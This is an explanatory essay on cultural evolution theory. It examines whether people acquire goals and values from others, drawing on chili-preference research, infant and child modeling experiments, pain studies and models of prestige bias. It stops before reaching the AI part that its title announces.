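# How Goals and Values Spread by Social Learning, and What Changes When People Learn Them from AI

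## What does it mean to inherit a goal from a culture?

Cultural evolution theory is the study of how beliefs, skills and wants pass from person to person, and how populations change as a result. Its founders studied what people learn using tools from population genetics, the mathematics biologists use to follow genes through a population. A person can learn from a neighbour how to make a fish trap and, less obviously, what to enjoy or strive for. The taste for chili peppers is a useful first example, because people who acquire it have to overcome an inborn aversion.

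Chili peppers contain capsaicin, a compound that activates a heat receptor called TRPV1 on sensory nerve endings. The burn is technically a pain signal rather than a taste, as Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022) explain in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, a review of 38 studies. Mammals generally avoid capsaicin, yet about a quarter of the world's adults now eat chilies routinely, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Plastic Are Values?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

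Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent a month in a village of 1,500 people near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, to find out how this happens. In an interview for WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?* (2015), he recalled that everyone there over the age of four or five loved hot chili. The village dogs and pigs ate the same sauce every day in the garbage, but when he offered some of them a cheese cracker and a cracker with chili sauce, none preferred the chili. The published figures are a little less clear-cut than he recalled. Siebert and colleagues report that 88% of the Mexican participants, aged 4 to 56, liked chili, compared with 68% of the Americans, aged 17 to 25. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) describes a later experiment in which two chimpanzees did gradually come to prefer the spicy crackers.

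Mexican families give small children tiny amounts of chili and increase the amount over the years. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, concluded that this gradual exposure seems to be enough to make the children like chili. People who like chili still feel the burn that puts others off, but they come to enjoy it.

It is unclear how much of the taste for chili is social. Henrich writes that children acquire it "without being pressured or compelled", because they want to be like the people they admire. In the original study, Rozin and Schiller are more cautious, listing social reward as one possible cause among several, along with the way chili livens up bland food and the thrill of a danger that the eater knows to be harmless. Rozin told his interviewer that he did not know the answer, though some part of it was social. Henrich's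 claim that children are not pressured also needs qualifying, since 77% of the Mexican mothers in the study spoke of pressure from a friend or sibling. In a Finnish study of 331 twins, genes accounted for an estimated 18% to 58% of the variation in liking for pungency. It seems safe to say that the family and the village determine whether a child meets chili often enough to come to like it, but it is still unclear how much admiration adds.

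### Culture, goals, values and norms

Researchers would call this taste a piece of culture. Their usual definition comes from the human ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) discusses it in detail. It defines culture as information that can affect what people do and that they pick up from other "members of their species" through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Richerson and Boyd take "information" to mean any mental state, conscious or not, that social learning produces or modifies and that affects behaviour, so the definition covers desires as well as facts. The word remains slippery, because they also hold that artefacts store some cultural information, and a clay pot has no mental states. The words "members of their species" also become awkward once people learn from AI systems.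 Mesoudi's encyclopedia entry *Cultural Evolution* (2024) omits them and counts any socially learned information as culture.

Social learning is learning influenced by observing others, being taught by them, or encountering what they have produced. Researchers contrast it with individual learning, in which a person learns directly from the environment, but the two almost always overlap. For example, a child learns that chili is bearable by tasting it herself, but she tastes it because someone else put it in the stew.

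Several words for what people want need separating:

- A **goal** is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. A **final goal** is one that a person wants for itself, and an **instrumental goal** is one that a person wants for what it leads to.
- A **preference** is a liking for one option over another. It need not move anyone to do anything.
- A **value** is a standard by which someone judges goals, actions or outcomes.
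- A **norm** is a rule about how members of a group should behave, which they back with approval and blame.

Food can illustrate the differences between preferences, instrumental goals, final goals, values and norms. A villager who likes hot sauce better than mild has a preference. If she plants chilies to sell, a good harvest is an instrumental goal, and she will switch to tomatoes when they pay better. If she wants to be the best cook in the village, and would want this even if it brought her nothing, that is a final goal, and a change in prices will not affect it. Rozin's lecture slides, *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, quote an old Spanish remark about the people of the Americas: "without chile, they do not think they are eating". The remark describes a value, a standard for what counts as a proper meal. It would become a norm if the neighbours thought less of a host who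 served bland food.

The difference between final and instrumental goals matters most for what follows. A person who has copied an instrumental goal has a reason to drop it once it stops working, but a copied final goal has no such built-in test.

### Variation, transmission and selection

*Cultural Evolution*, a handbook chapter by Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), gives three conditions for culture to evolve in the biologist's sense. Individuals must differ, the differences must pass from one individual to another, and some variants must be more likely than others to survive and spread. (A cultural variant is one of the alternative goals, beliefs or practices that people can learn socially.) Tastes in food clearly meet the first condition. As evidence for the second, 46% of the Americans who liked chili in Rozin and Schiller's study reported early exposure from their parents at home,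 compared with 6% of those who did not like it, though memories of childhood are weak evidence and parents also pass on genes. The third condition, selection, can be met because people who hold a variant live longer, or because they become prominent and others imitate them.

The biologist Richard Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia rejected the whole comparison in 1999. They argued that culture contains nothing analogous to reproduction or natural selection, and that the evolutionary scheme leaves out the relations of power that actually explain cultural change. Most of the field can accept the first point, because its models don't require cultural "genes" that copy themselves exactly. They require only a population in which a variant's frequency at one time depends on its frequency shortly before. The point about power is harder to dismiss for goals, because an employer or a school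 has far more opportunity than a neighbour to expose people to a goal, and a model that treats all learners and teachers alike leaves out this difference.

Humans pass on genes only from parent to child, but they pass on culture by three routes: vertical transmission (learning from parents), oblique transmission (learning from other adults of the older generation) and horizontal transmission (learning from peers). The route affects how fast culture changes, because a cultural trait that passes only from parent to child needs a generation for each step, while friends can pass one on in an afternoon. In 1986 the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza published one of the first attempts to measure these routes in the field, among the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people of the Central African Republic. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty,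 Kandler and colleagues, 2024) reports that they estimated vertical transmission to be extremely important, and that later studies replicated and refined the finding. Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza measured practical skills, such as foraging, because a learner can often name the person who taught a skill. Their method would be harder to apply to goals, because few people could say as confidently where they got their ambitions.

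Learners also choose, knowingly or not, whom and what to copy. The person or system that a learner copies is a role model. Researchers call any departure from random copying a bias, in the statistical sense, and four biases recur in the literature. Success bias is a tendency to copy those who visibly do well. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy those whom others respect, attend to and defer to. Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the most common variant with a probability greater than its share of the population, so if 60% of people follow a custom, more than 60% of learners adopt it. Content bias is a tendency to adopt a variant because of its own features, regardless of who holds it.

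### Order without a designer

Population thinking is the practice of adding up many small acts of learning to predict how a whole population will change. An example with invented numbers shows why this takes arithmetic. Suppose that a child whose parents like chili has a 90% chance of growing up to like it, that any other child has a 20% chance, and that all families are the same size. If 10% of one generation like chili, the share in the next is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 27%. It rises to 39% in the generation after that and to about 65% after ten generations. If everybody likes chili at the start, the share instead falls to 90%, then 83%, and keeps falling. Both populations approach two thirds, although nobody in them is aiming for that figure or even knows about it. At that share, the children who pick up the taste outside the home exactly replace those who don't get it from their parents.

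Selective copying can produce results that look designed. Chudek and colleagues imagine a young hunter deciding how long to make his arrows. He picks out the three best hunters around him and makes his own arrows the average length of theirs. Other learners do the same, generation after generation. Because hunting luck fluctuates and nobody copies perfectly, arrow lengths keep varying, so learners always have different lengths to select from. If there is a best length, arrows will converge on it under many conditions, even though nobody has studied aerodynamics or compared designs.

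The same chapter lists motivations among the things that such models can track, but extending them from arrows to goals needs care because arrows have an external test, which is whether the prey falls or runs away. If the young man copies what the best hunters want out of life instead of the length of their arrows, the copying will favour whatever goals successful hunters happen to have, whether or not those goals helped anyone hunt or made anyone happy. This still produces order, but not necessarily one that is good for the people in it.

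Over generations, this sort of process produces cumulative culture, a body of knowledge and practices that no individual could have devised alone. Chudek and colleagues illustrate this with the case of Alexander Pearce and seven other men, who escaped from a prison camp in Tasmania in 1822. They had a steel axe and spent three months in a green forest where Aboriginal people had lived for at least 35,000 years, but the only food they found came from stealing from the local foragers and eating one another. The men were presumably no less intelligent than the foragers, but they lacked the foragers' inherited know-how, which no one had planned as a whole because each contributor had altered only a small part of it.

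Many animals have traditions, but only humans unambiguously have cumulative culture, and Mesoudi reports no consensus on why. The evidence for cumulative culture concerns tools and techniques, where we can say what would count as an improvement. It is doubtful that goals improve over generations in any comparable sense, but cumulative culture does expand the set of goals a person can have. Nobody could want to become a chess grandmaster or win tenure before other people had developed chess and universities.

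Parents, preachers and advertisers try to design culture all the time. Population thinking and cumulative culture explain how a pattern can arise without anyone designing it, and why people's plans for culture often turn out differently once thousands of learners have shaped the result.

### A short history of the theory

Darwin remarked in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that languages and species form in ways that are "curiously parallel". Many of his contemporaries turned this idea into a theory that every society progresses from savagery to civilisation. That mistaken theory, and the racial politics that drew on it, led social scientists to abandon evolutionary accounts of culture early in the twentieth century, as Mesoudi (2017) recounts in *Pursuing Darwin’s curious parallel*.

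The modern theory grew out of a dispute about race. In the 1960s the physicist William Shockley and the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen made widely publicised claims about heredity, race and intelligence. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (Brinitzer, 2024) traces the field to population geneticists' response to these claims. Fogarty and colleagues give much the same account, and one of them, the geneticist Marcus Feldman, took part in that response. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, both at Stanford, set out to model mathematically how culture contributes to human traits. They published two models in 1973, one of which calculated how much relatives should resemble each other when families pass on both genes and culture. Their book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* followed in 1981.

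Boyd and Richerson added psychology to the earliest models, in which children learned from their parents or from random older members of the group. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), learners conform, pick out successful role models, and improve what they have copied by trial and error. Around the same time, the idea of the meme, which Richard Dawkins had proposed in 1976 as a cultural counterpart to the gene, became far better known to the public but never became established in science. The field has also been divided between Boyd and Richerson's "California school" and a "Paris school" around the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who holds that learners mostly reconstruct what they learn and seldom copy it. Richerson beat Sperber with over 70% of the vote when the new Cultural Evolution Society elected its first president in 2016.

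Henrich went furthest in applying the California approach to what people want. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), he argues that people acquire motivations from those around them much as they acquire techniques, and that norms often come with "internalized motivations" of their own. He cites an experiment in which participants received electric shocks. Those who had watched a role model report little pain had lower and steadier heart rates during the shocks and gave lower stress ratings. This is striking evidence that social learning can change how an experience feels as well as how people outwardly react to it. But it doesn't show that people acquire goals in the same way, because no participant had to adopt what another person was trying to achieve.

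## Do people take on others' goals, or only their methods?

We can rarely tell from everyday observation whether someone has picked up another person's goal or only a method, because the same behaviour fits both. Suppose a girl watches her aunt grow chilies for the market and then plants a plot of her own. She may have already wanted money and learned from her aunt how to earn it, or she may have come to share her aunt's ambition to be the best grower in the district.

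### What would count as learning a goal

We would have better evidence that the girl had learned a goal if she kept going after her aunt moved away, with nobody paying or praising her for it. While the aunt is still around, the girl may only be trying to please her.

If she pursued the goal by means her aunt never used, that would also suggest she had taken on the goal and not only the routine. When the routine fails, someone who has copied only that has nothing to fall back on, but someone who wants the best chilies in the district can try another seed or another field.

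It also matters whether the learner gives something up to pursue the goal. If two options are equally easy, a slight nudge can decide between them, so choosing what the role model chose reveals little. But if the girl gives up her free evenings for the plot, she presumably cares about something she gets from it.

Each of these signs can mislead on its own. Habits persist without reward, a flatterer will find new ways to please, and people give up a lot for methods they wrongly believe will work. Together the signs rule out most of these alternatives. They still don't prove that the goal is final, because the girl might persist, improvise and make sacrifices for money she expects years later. To test for this, someone would have to remove the payoff and see whether she carried on.

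### Infants who reach for the same toy

The earliest evidence comes from babies. *Do as I do* (Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward, 2008) reports three studies of 80 seven-month-olds. Each baby sat on a parent's lap across a table from an experimenter with two small toys in front of her. She greeted the baby, turned to one toy with an "Oooh!", grasped it and held on for five seconds. Then she let go, pushed both toys within the baby's reach and said it was the baby's turn. She repeated this six times with a new pair of toys each time, and the researchers recorded which toy the baby touched first.

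The 16 infants who saw a woman grasp a toy chose the same toy on 63% of trials. Another 16 saw her rest the back of her hand on a toy, which infants their age do not seem to interpret as an attempt to get anything. They chose that toy on 51% of trials, about chance. Both groups had looked at the toy she touched about 2.7 seconds longer than at the other one, so a difference in attention does not explain the difference in their choices.

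In the second study, the toys were out of the experimenter's reach. She stretched towards one, opening and closing her hand, but never got it. Infants who watched this chose the same toy on 66% of trials, while infants who had seen her point at a toy chose that toy on 42%. The struggling hand drew more attention than the pointing finger, so the third study repeated the failed reach with the hand held still, and infants chose the toy she had reached for on 67% of trials.

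The infants who watched the failed reaches never saw the experimenter get the toy, so they could not have been copying a result. They must have worked out what she was trying to get.

These groups were small, however, and the evidence is uneven. The difference between the grasp and the back of the hand is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The results for the failed reaches are stronger. Infants in both failed-reach groups chose the experimenter's toy reliably more often than chance. But both studies used the same pointing group for comparison, and that group happened to choose her toy on fewer than half of the trials, so the gap looks bigger than it would against a group that chose at random.

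This is weak evidence that the infants learned a goal. The experimenter was still sitting there, only moments had passed, and the infant could easily take either toy. The infants also used the most obvious means available, reaching. In this research, a "goal" is just the object of a single reach, which is much narrower than an ambition. A simpler explanation is that the infant treats the adult's reach as a hint about which toy is more fun. She would still want a good toy, as she did before, and would have learned only which one to choose.

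*A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* (Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) cites this experiment as evidence that people culturally acquire goals, often from infancy. I would conclude only that by seven months, infants can recognise what someone is reaching for, and that this can influence what they reach for next.

Older children are better at pursuing an adult's goal by new means. In an experiment by Meltzoff (1995), which Hamlin and colleagues summarise, 18-month-olds watched an adult drop an object just outside a container, or try and fail to push a peg into a hole. The children then did what the adult had attempted, as often as when they had seen the action succeed. Other researchers found the same at 15 months but not at 12. Children of about 18 months will also reach an adult's goal by a different method, if the adult's action had a clear end state. These results are evidence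 that children can separate a goal from the movements that serve it, but they don't show that children continue to want the goal after the game ends.

Whether people take on a goal also seems to depend on who or what has it. When seven-month-olds took the same kind of test with a self-propelled box in place of a person, they did not reproduce the box's goal, although infants in an earlier experiment had looked at such a box as though they recognised that its movement had a goal.

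### Children who give away their winnings

Experiments on generosity can test whether a child will make a sacrifice for a goal, because a child who gives something away has less left. Researchers can also check what the child does when the role model is out of the room.

Rosenhan and White (1966), in *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior*, had fourth- and fifth-graders play a bowling game once with an adult present and once without. Whenever the adult won gift certificates, the adult donated half to a charity. Some of the children who had watched the adult also donated when they played alone, while none of the children in a control group, who had no such adult to watch, gave anything.

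This looks much closer to a learned goal than anything the infants did, because the children gave up a prize they could have kept, with no adult beside them to approve. But they had played with the adult beforehand, so they had a chance to practise giving as well as see it done. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether watching alone would have been enough.

*The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children* (White, 1967) compared children who only watched a role model, children who watched and could then choose to practise giving, and children whom the experimenter required to practise. White measured what they gave in private, both immediately and after several days. Children who had only watched did not show significantly more altruism, and White concluded that watching alone was not enough to make children give when the stakes were reasonably high.

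White's result counts against the idea that children simply absorb the goals of the adults around them. It suggests that a child can see a goal, understand it and have every opportunity to pursue it, and still not adopt it when that means giving up something she wants. But watching may have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

Practice is itself hard to interpret. A child who has already put certificates in the charity box may have begun to care about the people the charity helps, or she may equally have learned a rule for this particular game, that winners share. In another round of bowling, she would behave the same way in either case. Her behaviour would differ if she had the chance to help the charity in another way, such as by giving up an afternoon, because a child who had learned only the rule for the game would have no reason to do so.

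Henrich and colleagues' claim that people culturally acquire altruistic preferences relies on a later experiment on generosity by Rushton (1975). Rushton was right to ask whether generosity lasts, because after a delay, embarrassment and the wish to please have had time to wear off. But we can't tell from persistence alone whether a child wants to help or remembers a rule.

Bandura and Kupers (1964) studied the standards by which children reward themselves. Such a standard is a value in this report's terms, because a child uses it to judge her own performance. These standards are useful to study because a child who follows a strict one, treating herself only after a very good score, goes without treats she could otherwise have had. Learning a strict standard could also change her goals indirectly, by changing which results she counts as success.

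Some evidence from outside these experiments suggests that children come to share the priorities of adults in their own society. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a comparison of children from several cultures who could share two treats or keep both. Up to the age of seven or eight, older children were more likely than younger ones to keep both. After that, American children became much more generous, Aka children did the same a little later, and Fijian children grew still more likely to keep both into early adolescence. The older children's choices tended to resemble those of adults from their culture in similar games.

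These cultural differences appeared only in the version of the game where being generous meant giving something up. That fits the idea that choices requiring no sacrifice are a poor guide to what people have learned to want. However, the children weren't randomly assigned to their societies, and their families differed in wealth, schooling and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning from adults. The older children may also have better understood what their community expected of them. In that case, the results would be evidence that they had learned a norm, which people can follow without wanting what it is meant to achieve.

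### What a tough role model changes

The pain experiments test whether social learning changes what people feel or only what they are willing to say.

Koban and Wager (2015) note in *Beyond Conformity* that researchers often explain social influence as conformity. On this account, other people affect our decisions and what we communicate, but not the underlying sensation. A student who has just watched someone calmly take a series of shocks may find the shocks as painful as before but feel silly complaining.

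Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well people can tell two stimuli apart from how readily they apply a label such as "painful". The first quantity is sensitivity. The second is response bias. A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of strong shocks that a participant calls painful, F is the share of weak shocks that she calls painful, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve.

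In an example with invented numbers, a student calls 84% of strong shocks and 50% of weak ones painful before watching a tough role model. These shares convert to z-scores of about 1 and 0, and d′ is the difference between them, 1. Afterwards she calls 50% of the strong shocks and 16% of the weak ones painful. The z-scores are now 0 and about −1, so d′ is still 1. She can tell the shocks apart as well as before, but she is more reluctant to call either kind painful.

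*Cognitive strategies and social modeling determinants of pain* (1978), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, applied this kind of analysis to 60 women undergraduates who received electrical stimulation through the skin. It reports that coping strategies and social influences both strongly affected their response to pain. In a second thesis, *The effects of videotaped modeling and imagined analgesia on acute pain*, participants were exposed to heat 30 times at each level and rated each exposure from zero to six, or seven if they pulled away. Watching a tolerant role model on video lowered their readiness to report pain (their response bias), but lowered their sensitivity only at the mildest level.

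If d′ stays the same but response bias changes, people may have felt less pain or only complained less. The student in my example would have produced exactly the same figures if she had felt both shocks as milder by the same amount. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that the role model mostly changed what people said.

The shock experiment Henrich cites also recorded heart rates, which were lower in people who had watched the tough role model. This helps because a lower heart rate is hard to fake out of politeness. But heart rate doesn't measure pain directly, and people who expect to cope may be calmer even if the shocks hurt just as much.

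Even if the shocks really did hurt less, that only made it easier to pursue some goals that the participants might already have had. Someone who has learned to bear pain can take up distance running or boxing, which may have looked attractive before but too unpleasant. To an observer, this could easily look like a new ambition.

### Wanting it, or seeing that it is possible

The same difficulty affects most research on role models. Someone who sets out to do what a role model has done may have taken on a new goal, or she may have learned that a goal she already had is achievable.

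A simple model of choice makes the problem clearer. Suppose a person pursues a goal when

p × v > c

where p is the chance of success as she sees it, v is how much she wants the outcome, and c is what she expects the attempt to cost her. A role model can change any of the three. Only a change in v is a change in what she wants, but other people see only whether she tries.

Two hypothetical girls live in a village where no woman has ever led the council. Each values the position at 100 and thinks she has a 1% chance of getting it, so her expected benefit from pursuing it is 1. The effort would be worthwhile only if the expected benefit were more than 5, so neither tries. Then a woman takes office. The first girl now thinks her own chance is about 10%, which raises her expected benefit to 10. The second girl still thinks her chance is 1%, but she admires the new leader so much that she now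 values the position at 1,000, so her expected benefit is also 10. Both start preparing, and they work equally hard, so a researcher who counted their hours of study would find no difference between them.

If both girls learned that their chance of getting the job was only 1% after all, the first would give up and the second would carry on. Another way to tell the girls apart would be to ask them, before and after the woman took office, how much they would want the job if they were sure to get it. The first girl would give the same answer both times, while the second would want it much more after the woman took office.

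This suggests several ways to separate information from preference. Without showing people a role model, a researcher can tell them what is possible and see whether that is enough for them to adopt the goal. She can show them a role model who tries and fails, which gives them no reason to think success is likely. Or she can choose an activity everyone already knows how to do, so that people have little to learn from the role model about whether it can be done.

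Some of the laboratory studies come close to these designs, though most addressed other questions. In Hamlin and colleagues' second and third studies, infants saw failed reaches for a toy, which gave them no evidence that it was obtainable, and they chose it anyway. A change in p is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the infants may have learned that the toy was worth having.

White's experiment separates goals from methods more clearly. Children who had only watched the role model knew that they could give winnings to charity, and how to do it. By White's account, knowing this wasn't enough to make them give, so something other than ignorance held them back. They may have lacked the desire to give, but they may also have lacked confidence or habit, which practice could supply without changing what they wanted.

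The problem is harder in the field because people's choices also depend on money, law and their families. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied Brazilian soap operas and family size. A woman who has fewer children after years of watching small families on television may have come to want a small family. Or she may have already wanted one and learned from television that other couples manage it and that nobody thinks less of them. Birth records would look the same in both cases. Records of how many children women said they wanted before and after they started watching would be more informative, particularly for women who already had access to contraception and knew how to use it.

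Beaman and colleagues (2012) studied women village leaders and the aspirations of girls in India, a case close to that of my two imaginary girls. People seldom say that they aspire to something they think is impossible, so when a girl's stated aspirations rise, her hopes may have changed, or she may only think her chances are better. A woman leader may also persuade the girl's parents to let her stay in school, and the girl could then pursue an ambition she had always had.

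Bernard and colleagues showed documentaries about local role models in Ethiopia. Viewers may find someone from a similar background easier to admire, but they also learn more about their own chances from that person's success. A farmer learns more about his prospects from the success of a man with the same soil and schooling than from a billionaire's. If a film like this changes what viewers attempt, I would first suspect a change in p, unless they also persist when their early attempts go badly.

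Information still matters. For someone who runs a school or a development programme, it may be enough that a girl now tries for a job she had ruled out. For a theory of how goals spread, though, it matters whether people have acquired a new goal or learned that an existing one is achievable. A whole population can want something without pursuing it, then start within a year of learning that it is achievable. They can stop just as quickly if the news turns out to be wrong. If people have come to want something different, correcting their beliefs will not undo that change.

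### When methods turn into goals

So far I have treated beliefs and desires as separate, but one can alter the other. In the extracts on Overcoming Bias, Henrich notes that runners enjoy an activity most people find painful, and that weightlifters come to love sore muscles. In experiments he cites, people who believed that a painful treatment was helping their muscles experienced it differently. They produced more of the body's own painkilling chemicals and could tolerate more pain.

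People can acquire a new final goal without copying one from someone else. A man might take up running because a friend tells him it is good for his heart. At that point he has copied a method for staying healthy, which he already wanted. Believing that the ache of running is doing him good makes it easier to bear, and after a few months he looks forward to it. By then he may run for its own sake, and might carry on even if his doctor told him that walking was just as healthy. The children in the Mexican village Rozin studied may have come to love chili in a similar way, by eating it repeatedly before they liked it. White's finding that observation was not enough is consistent with this, since practice may also have played a part.

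Social institutions may also change what people strive for without giving them a goal to copy. Henrich and colleagues report that in societies where marriage is monogamous and people expect fathers to help with childcare, men's testosterone falls when they marry and again when their first child is born. There is little sign of this fall in societies where married men can seek more wives. Laboratory studies have linked testosterone to status seeking, so marriage norms may reduce how hard some men compete. But this argument combines a comparison between societies with separate laboratory findings, and does not show that a marriage norm changed any particular man's ambitions.

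Researchers who test people soon after they copy a method may therefore miss a goal that develops later. The girl with the chili plot might at first copy her aunt's method to earn money, then several harvests later refuse a better-paid job because she wants to see how a new variety turns out. Researchers who tested her in the first week would correctly conclude that she had learned only a method.

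## Whose goals do people copy?

In most of the experiments described above, the researchers chose the role model and the child had nobody else to watch. The girl with the chili plot can choose from a whole village. Her aunt wants to win the district prize, a neighbour wants to move to the city, and the best hunter wants to be left alone in the forest. If young people picked role models at random, each of these goals would stay about as common as it is now, with some variation by chance. If many of them pick the same few people, those people's goals tend to become more common.

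The best-known theory of how people choose whom to copy comes from Henrich and another anthropologist, Francisco Gil-White. They published it in 2001 to explain prestige, which they define as "freely conferred deference". By this they mean the respect, gifts and help that people give to someone who can't force them to.

### Paying to watch a good hunter

In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) theorize that our ancestors became good enough at learning by observation for it to matter whom they observed. A young man who copied a good hunter ate better than one who copied a poor hunter, so natural selection favoured people who could rank potential role models and wanted to learn from the best.

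This gave good hunters something to trade. Learning to hunt takes long, close observation, and a hunter can refuse to take anyone along. Learners therefore competed for his company by helping with his work, praising him in public and giving him presents. The anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown similarly saw younger men among the Andaman Islanders attach themselves to men known for their skill, generosity and even temper, and help them with jobs such as cutting a canoe.

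Once learners were deferring to skilled people in return for access to them, a newcomer could save time by watching the learners to decide whom to copy, a shortcut called prestige bias. *Rethinking prestige bias* (Chellappoo, 2020) points out that even the best hunters can go a long time without a large kill, which makes hunting skill hard to judge directly. A newcomer might need months of results to rank the hunters, but she can see in an evening whom the others listen to and imitate.

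The learner still doesn't know what to copy. Suppose the best hunter leaves early in the morning, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these might explain his success, and even he may not know which ones do. Henrich and his co-authors therefore expect learners to copy most of what he does, in "bundles", including useless habits.

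The bundle of traits a learner copies from the hunter can include his goals. His ambition may well be why he gets up early, so it is as sensible to copy as the feather. But she can't see his ambition as she can see the feather, so she has to guess at it from what he does and says, and she may guess wrong.

### Admiration, fear and results

People also defer to those who frighten them. Henrich and Gil-White call this dominance, and they regard it as much older than prestige because other primates have it too. People seek out a prestigious man but avoid a dominant one when they can. Henrich and colleagues report that prestige and dominance rankings were uncorrelated in university sports teams, and that prestigious players tended to be kind and to be asked for advice on many topics.

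The difference matters for goals because someone who goes along with a bully has a reason to stop as soon as he leaves. Henrich and colleagues built a mathematical model of cooperation that shows how much depends on this. Each follower copies the leader's choice to cooperate or not with probability p, and what she copied stays with her with probability s. Otherwise she goes back to what she learned as a child. In a large group, cooperation spreads over the generations when

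s × p² × b > c

where c is what cooperating costs a person and b is what the whole group gains from it. The p is squared because two followers come to resemble each other through the leader only if both copy him. If p is 0.7 and everything sticks, the benefit has to be about twice the cost. If only half of it sticks, the benefit has to be about four times the cost. If nothing sticks, no benefit is large enough, however obedient the followers are at the time.

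Success bias is easy to confuse with prestige bias. A learner who copies a man because she has seen the meat he brings home is using success. If she copies him because she has seen the crowd around him, she is using prestige, which is only indirect evidence of his success. People may have gathered around him because of the meat, or because they saw others doing so.

*Prestige-biased social learning*, a review by Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), distinguishes two kinds of prestige cue. First-order cues, such as age, confidence, a job title or a good suit, belong to the person. Second-order cues are the ways other people treat that person. Both depend on what a group already values. A suit brings little prestige on the punk scene, where a multicoloured Mohawk might bring more, and a footballer has no prestige among people who don't care about football.

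A group's values determine who gains prestige, and those people then influence what the next generation values. Copying hunting techniques doesn't create a loop in the same way. Prestige can also lag behind changes in what a group needs. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters still earned respect as hunting became less important, but hunting skill no longer gave a man influence in village meetings, while schooling and fluent Spanish did. A boy who copied the goals of respected hunters would have learned to value a skill that his village needed less and less.

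### How a few people's goals spread

Suppose a village has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are prestigious. Eighty of the prestigious adults want to move to the city, and so do 180 of the other 900, which makes 26% of all adults. Now suppose 1,000 young people each copy the goals of one adult, and half of them choose someone prestigious. Of the 500 who copy a prestigious adult, 80% (400 people) come to want to move. Of the 500 who copy someone else, 20% (100 people) do. Half of the young people now want to move, compared with 26% of the adults, even though the city has become no more attractive and nobody has argued for moving.

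In general, the share of learners who acquire a goal is

m × a + (1 − m) × r

where m is the share of all copying that goes to prestigious people, a is the share of prestigious people who hold the goal, and r is the share of everyone else who holds it. If the prestigious tenth received only a tenth of the copying, the result would be 26% again.

Whether the goal spreads further depends on who becomes prestigious in the new generation. If people gain prestige regardless of whether they want to leave, half of the prestigious and half of the rest will hold the goal, and its share will stay at 50%. If 80% of the prestigious hold it in each generation, its share will rise to 63% in the next generation, then to 71%, and gradually approach 80%. Prestige bias by itself therefore raises a goal's share only once. The goal keeps spreading only if it remains more common among prestigious people, perhaps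 because wanting it helps people become prestigious.

*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) reports simulations in which 10% of the population had ten times as much prestige as everyone else. If learners chose whom to copy strictly in proportion to prestige, that tenth would receive about 53% of the copying. The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption, so it is hard to say whether a tenth of adults ever receive half of the copying.

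Nakata and colleagues compared fixed prestige, such as that of a title, with prestige that grows each time someone is copied. Their simulated populations had 100 members and two cultural variants, and members occasionally switched variant at random. When prestige was fixed, the variants' popularity usually changed gradually. When prestige grew with copying, nearly everyone ended up copying the same individual, so if that individual switched, almost the whole population could switch in one step. The researchers concede that this much concentration is unrealistic, but they see a resemblance to trends on social networking sites.

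The more that learners rely on one another's choices, the less it matters which variant is better. In a model by Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, learners choose one after another, and each can see both how successful a role model seems and how many people have already copied him. Success bias then acts like natural selection. Prestige bias acts like genetic drift, the random change in frequencies that is strongest in small populations, because whoever attracts the first few learners tends to attract more. A population of N people behaves as though it had only

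Nₑ = αN + (1 − α)

members, where α is the weight that learners give to success and 1 − α is the weight they give to prestige. If one person in the population starts with a new variant that has a relative advantage of d, its chance of eventually taking over is approximately

(1 − e^(−2dNₑ/N)) / (1 − e^(−2dNₑ))

In a population of 1,000, a variant that is 0.5% better than the usual one has about a 1% chance of taking over if learners look only at success. If α is 0.1, Nₑ falls to about 101 and the chance falls to 0.16%, hardly more than the 0.1% chance of a variant with no advantage. When the better variant does take over, it does so faster under strong prestige bias.

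These figures assume that learners can at least roughly tell which variant is better. Final goals have no outside test, so luck alone may determine which ones spread.

### What the tests have found

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) ran the best-known test with children. Three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders watch one woman for ten seconds and ignore another. The women then showed which foods, drinks and objects they preferred, and the children chose between the same items. Egozi and Ram report that the odds of a child following the watched woman were more than twice the odds of following the other. The bystanders gave no sign that she was good at anything, so their attention alone seems to have led children to copy her preferences.

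Researchers disagree about how widely this effect applied. According to Henrich and colleagues, when bystanders paid attention to a woman using an object, children became 13 times as likely to copy her use of a different object and four times as likely to copy her choice of food or drink. Jiménez and Mesoudi read the second of the two studies as finding an effect only in the domain where the bystanders had paid attention. Chellappoo likewise describes the effect as significant in some domains but not others. If prestige works only within a domain, someone who admires a hunter will copy his arrows but not his ambitions.

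Field data from Fiji suggest some spillover. Villagers who regarded someone as the best yam grower were seven times as willing to learn about yams from that person, and two to three times as willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants. However, these are all practical skills, and someone who is good at growing yams may be good at the others too.

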